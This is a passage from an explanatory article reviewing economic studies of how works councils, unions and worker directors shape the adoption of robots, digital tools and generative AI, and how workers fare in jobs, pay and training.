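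After three years, about 12 percent of these workers had left their original plant. Robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay in plants with a works council, but had no such effect in plants without one. In plants without a council, robots also made workers about 1 point less likely to have a job anywhere. The difference was larger for people aged 55 and over, whose chances of having a job fell by about 3 points because of robots when there was no council.

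Works councils had no effect on average pay, as expected, since they have no formal power to negotiate wages. But robots led to pay cuts for routine manual workers only in plants without a council, a difference of about 3.5 percent. Councils can influence a worker's pay grade, so they can stop an employer from downgrading someone whose job a robot has simplified.

The effect on job security appeared only where employers could easily find new staff. Where labor was scarce, plants with and without a council kept their workers, presumably because replacing workers was expensive. Worker representation therefore matters most when individual workers have the least bargaining power.

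The study found no sign that works councils kept robots out. Plants with councils were as likely to adopt robots, and had as many per worker. But they chose different ones. The share of robots that work behind a safety fence, which are usually larger and more productive, was 17 points higher. Plants with councils also trained more of their workers while installing robots, and their productivity later rose further above that of other plants:

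| Gap between robot-adopting plants with and without a works council | Before adoption | During adoption | After adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers receiving training | 5 points higher | 15 points higher | 7 points higher |
| Value added per worker | 12% higher | 16% higher | 30% higher |

Only the training gap during adoption and the productivity gap afterward are statistically significant. These comparisons cover fewer than 300 plants, and the economists present them as descriptive patterns rather than proof that councils caused the differences. Workers choose whether to elect a council, and those who do may work for better-run companies. The finding on job security is stronger because it comes from comparing the same workers before and after robots arrived, and it holds after controlling for plant size and other investments.

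The results fit the voice theory fairly well, except that plants with councils did not adopt fewer robots, as they should have if councils blocked the least profitable ones. The training may explain more of the productivity gap than filtering out bad investments does.

The gains also went to people who already had jobs. Plants with councils kept more of their staff but hired fewer new people, and total employment grew about equally in plants with and without councils. Similarly, *Unions and Automation Risk*, which used a panel of individual workplaces, found that automation led non-union workplaces, but not unionized ones, to hire more junior and unskilled production workers. Hollywood's residuals similarly favor insiders.

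### Do representatives keep technology out?

Studies of other kinds of equipment have reached conflicting answers, even within Germany. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019), in *Do German works councils counter or foster the implementation of digital technologies?*, found that workplaces with a works council had significantly less digital technology, but that councils encouraged it where many people did physically demanding jobs. Workers have more reason to welcome a machine that does the lifting than software that does the paperwork they are paid for. Stettes, in *Areas of conflict and the role of works councils*, used a 2022 survey by the German Economic Institute, which employers' associations fund, and found no significant difference in the number of digital technologies between workplaces with and without a council.

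In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) examined more than 20,000 workplaces across Europe and found that those with employee representatives used more robots and other advanced technology. They concluded that representatives influence training, working hours and the organization of work in ways that make new technology more useful. But because their data come from a single point in time, they can't rule out that prosperous employers are more likely to have both representatives and robots.

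A study by Burdin and co-authors tested how worker representation affects the use of software that monitors workers. In many European countries, workers are entitled to representatives only once a workplace reaches a certain size, so the study compared workplaces just above and just below that threshold, which should otherwise be similar. Those with representatives used more digital monitoring, which is surprising because German works councils can veto it. Employers that find it harder to dismiss people may have more reason to watch them, or workers may accept monitoring more readily when someone can limit how the employer uses the data.

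The strongest evidence against the hold-up theory comes from research on worker representatives on company boards. Small German stock corporations that incorporated before August 1994 had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards, while those that incorporated later did not. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared the two groups, using limited liability companies, whose rules stayed the same, as a check. Worker directors had no effect on wages or on the share of income that went to labor. In the long run, firms with worker directors had 40 to 50 percent more capital, such as buildings and machinery.

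Worker directors did not deter these firms from investing, but that may be because the directors took none of the proceeds. A minority on a board can ask questions and pass on information, but it cannot strike. The study therefore shows that giving workers a voice in decisions need not deter investment, but it leaves open what happens when workers can also demand a large share of the proceeds.

In Norway, unions may have sped up automation. Kostøl and Svarstad (2023), in *Trade unions and the process of technological change*, found that unions raised the relative pay of routine workers, whom machines can replace, and this led employers to want fewer of them. Some unions, however, appeared to protect routine jobs directly. Bryson and Dale-Olsen, who studied Britain and Norway, argue that unions prefer new products to labor-saving methods. They found that local bargaining led to more new products,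 either alone or together with new technology.

### Studies of AI

Few studies have yet examined AI and worker representation. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project that began in November 2025, calls the subject "largely unstudied" and will compare German firms until September 2028. Germany's main employer survey first asked about generative AI in 2025, according to IAB (2026), the employment research institute that runs it.

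The most relevant American study is Park, Lee and colleagues' *Labor Unions and AI Investment*, which is still under peer review. It follows public companies before and after their workers unionized. After unionization, companies became more cautious about investing in AI, especially where workers felt insecure in their jobs and AI was likely to disrupt operations. But AI investment added more to the market value of unionized companies, particularly those with good labor relations.

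The voice theory predicts this, since managers who must justify each project to a union should choose better ones. But the paper's summary gives no figures, so the caution could be slight or severe. The study also measures AI investment by the skills of a company's staff, which would probably miss a company that only rents a chatbot. And a rise in market value benefits shareholders, but it doesn't show whether workers kept their jobs or got a raise.

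German works councils have a legal right to take part in decisions about new technology, but many have to fight to use it. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack (2026), in *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 385 companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, all of them with a works council. The share using AI in regular operations rose from 50 to 62 percent. In 2025, only 53 percent of councils took part in introducing new technology, and 35 percent took part in planning it, when companies make many of the important choices. Only 17 percent had used their right to an outside expert on AI, and 28 percent were arguing with management over what counted as AI.

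Agreements on AI are becoming more common, but most companies still have none. Four councils reported having one in 2024, and 31 did in 2025. Among the 160 companies in both surveys, the number with an agreement rose from 2 to 12.

Managers at companies where AI had raised productivity said their companies used the gains in several ways: 82 percent put the time saved into better products and fewer errors, 70 percent reduced overtime, and 40 percent cut staff. The survey cannot show whether the councils limited staff cuts, because every company in it had a council. Managers may also be more willing to talk about quality than about layoffs.

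Two European studies compare workers with more and less influence. A 2023 OECD report by Cazes found that, among employers that had adopted AI, working conditions were better at those with worker representatives. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. It found that people whose jobs suited generative AI were more likely to use it, and that the link was stronger where employees had a say in decisions at work. But the study measured personal influence rather than union membership, and people with more influence often have more skilled jobs. Henseke found no clear sign that AI had yet changed which tasks people did.

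Most of those interviews took place in early 2024, when 12 percent of European workers used generative AI at work. In the United States, the share rose from 26 percent in late 2024 to 43 percent in early 2026. Any effect of AI on jobs may have been too recent or too small for the survey to detect.

Collective bargaining may also miss much of the AI that people use at work. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, surveyed nearly 10,000 German employees in 2024. Sixty-four percent used AI tools at work, but only about a third of those users said their employer had introduced their main tool. A clause that requires notice before an employer brings in AI does not apply when an employee opens a chatbot in a browser. People who used an employer's tool got more training and reported larger productivity gains, but they also faced more supervision by AI. A union that pushes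 for official tools to regulate them could therefore expose its members to more of that supervision.

### Why the findings differ

American companies can often avoid a union by moving work to another site, and many try to, whereas German companies are subject to the law on works councils anywhere in Germany. The fall in patents after American union votes may therefore reflect how easily companies can move work as much as what unions demand.

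German councils also have less power to take a share of the proceeds, since they can neither strike nor negotiate wages. They can influence layoffs, training and pay grades, the areas where Findeisen and colleagues found effects. American unions negotiate over pay and job security together, so employers have more reason to fear the hold-up problem.

The kind of technology also matters. Workers may welcome a robot that lifts heavy parts, and a company that buys one needs people to run it. Generative AI can do much of the work of a writer or a customer-service agent, and an employer can rent it by the month. Hold-up should be less of a risk with rented software because the company can cancel it if the union asks for too much. But the company also needs its workers' cooperation less, and that need gave the German councils their bargaining power.

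The evidence that unions keep existing technology out of workplaces is generally weak. The American patent study is good evidence that unions can reduce invention, and the new study of AI suggests that they make companies more careful. Better evidence shows that worker representatives influence which machines a company buys and who keeps a job afterward. Workers have mostly shared in the gains through job security and protection from pay cuts rather than higher wages.

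These studies mostly compare workplaces with and without union representation, regardless of their contracts' terms on technology. None tests limits as strict as those in the East Coast dockworkers' contract or the guilds' terms on synthetic performers. Many contracts have no terms on technology at all. In a 2025 survey of 1,634 American union members, 62 percent reported no contract terms on automated management or surveillance, or didn't know of any, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). In the service employees' union, 55 percent of members reported at least one such term, compared with only 17 percent in AFSCME, a large public employees' union.

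A better test would compare employers whose workers belong to the same union but have different contracts. Only some NewsGuild contracts mention AI, so researchers could compare layoffs and AI use at newspapers with and without such terms. They would still have to account for the fact that the strongest local unions probably won those terms first.
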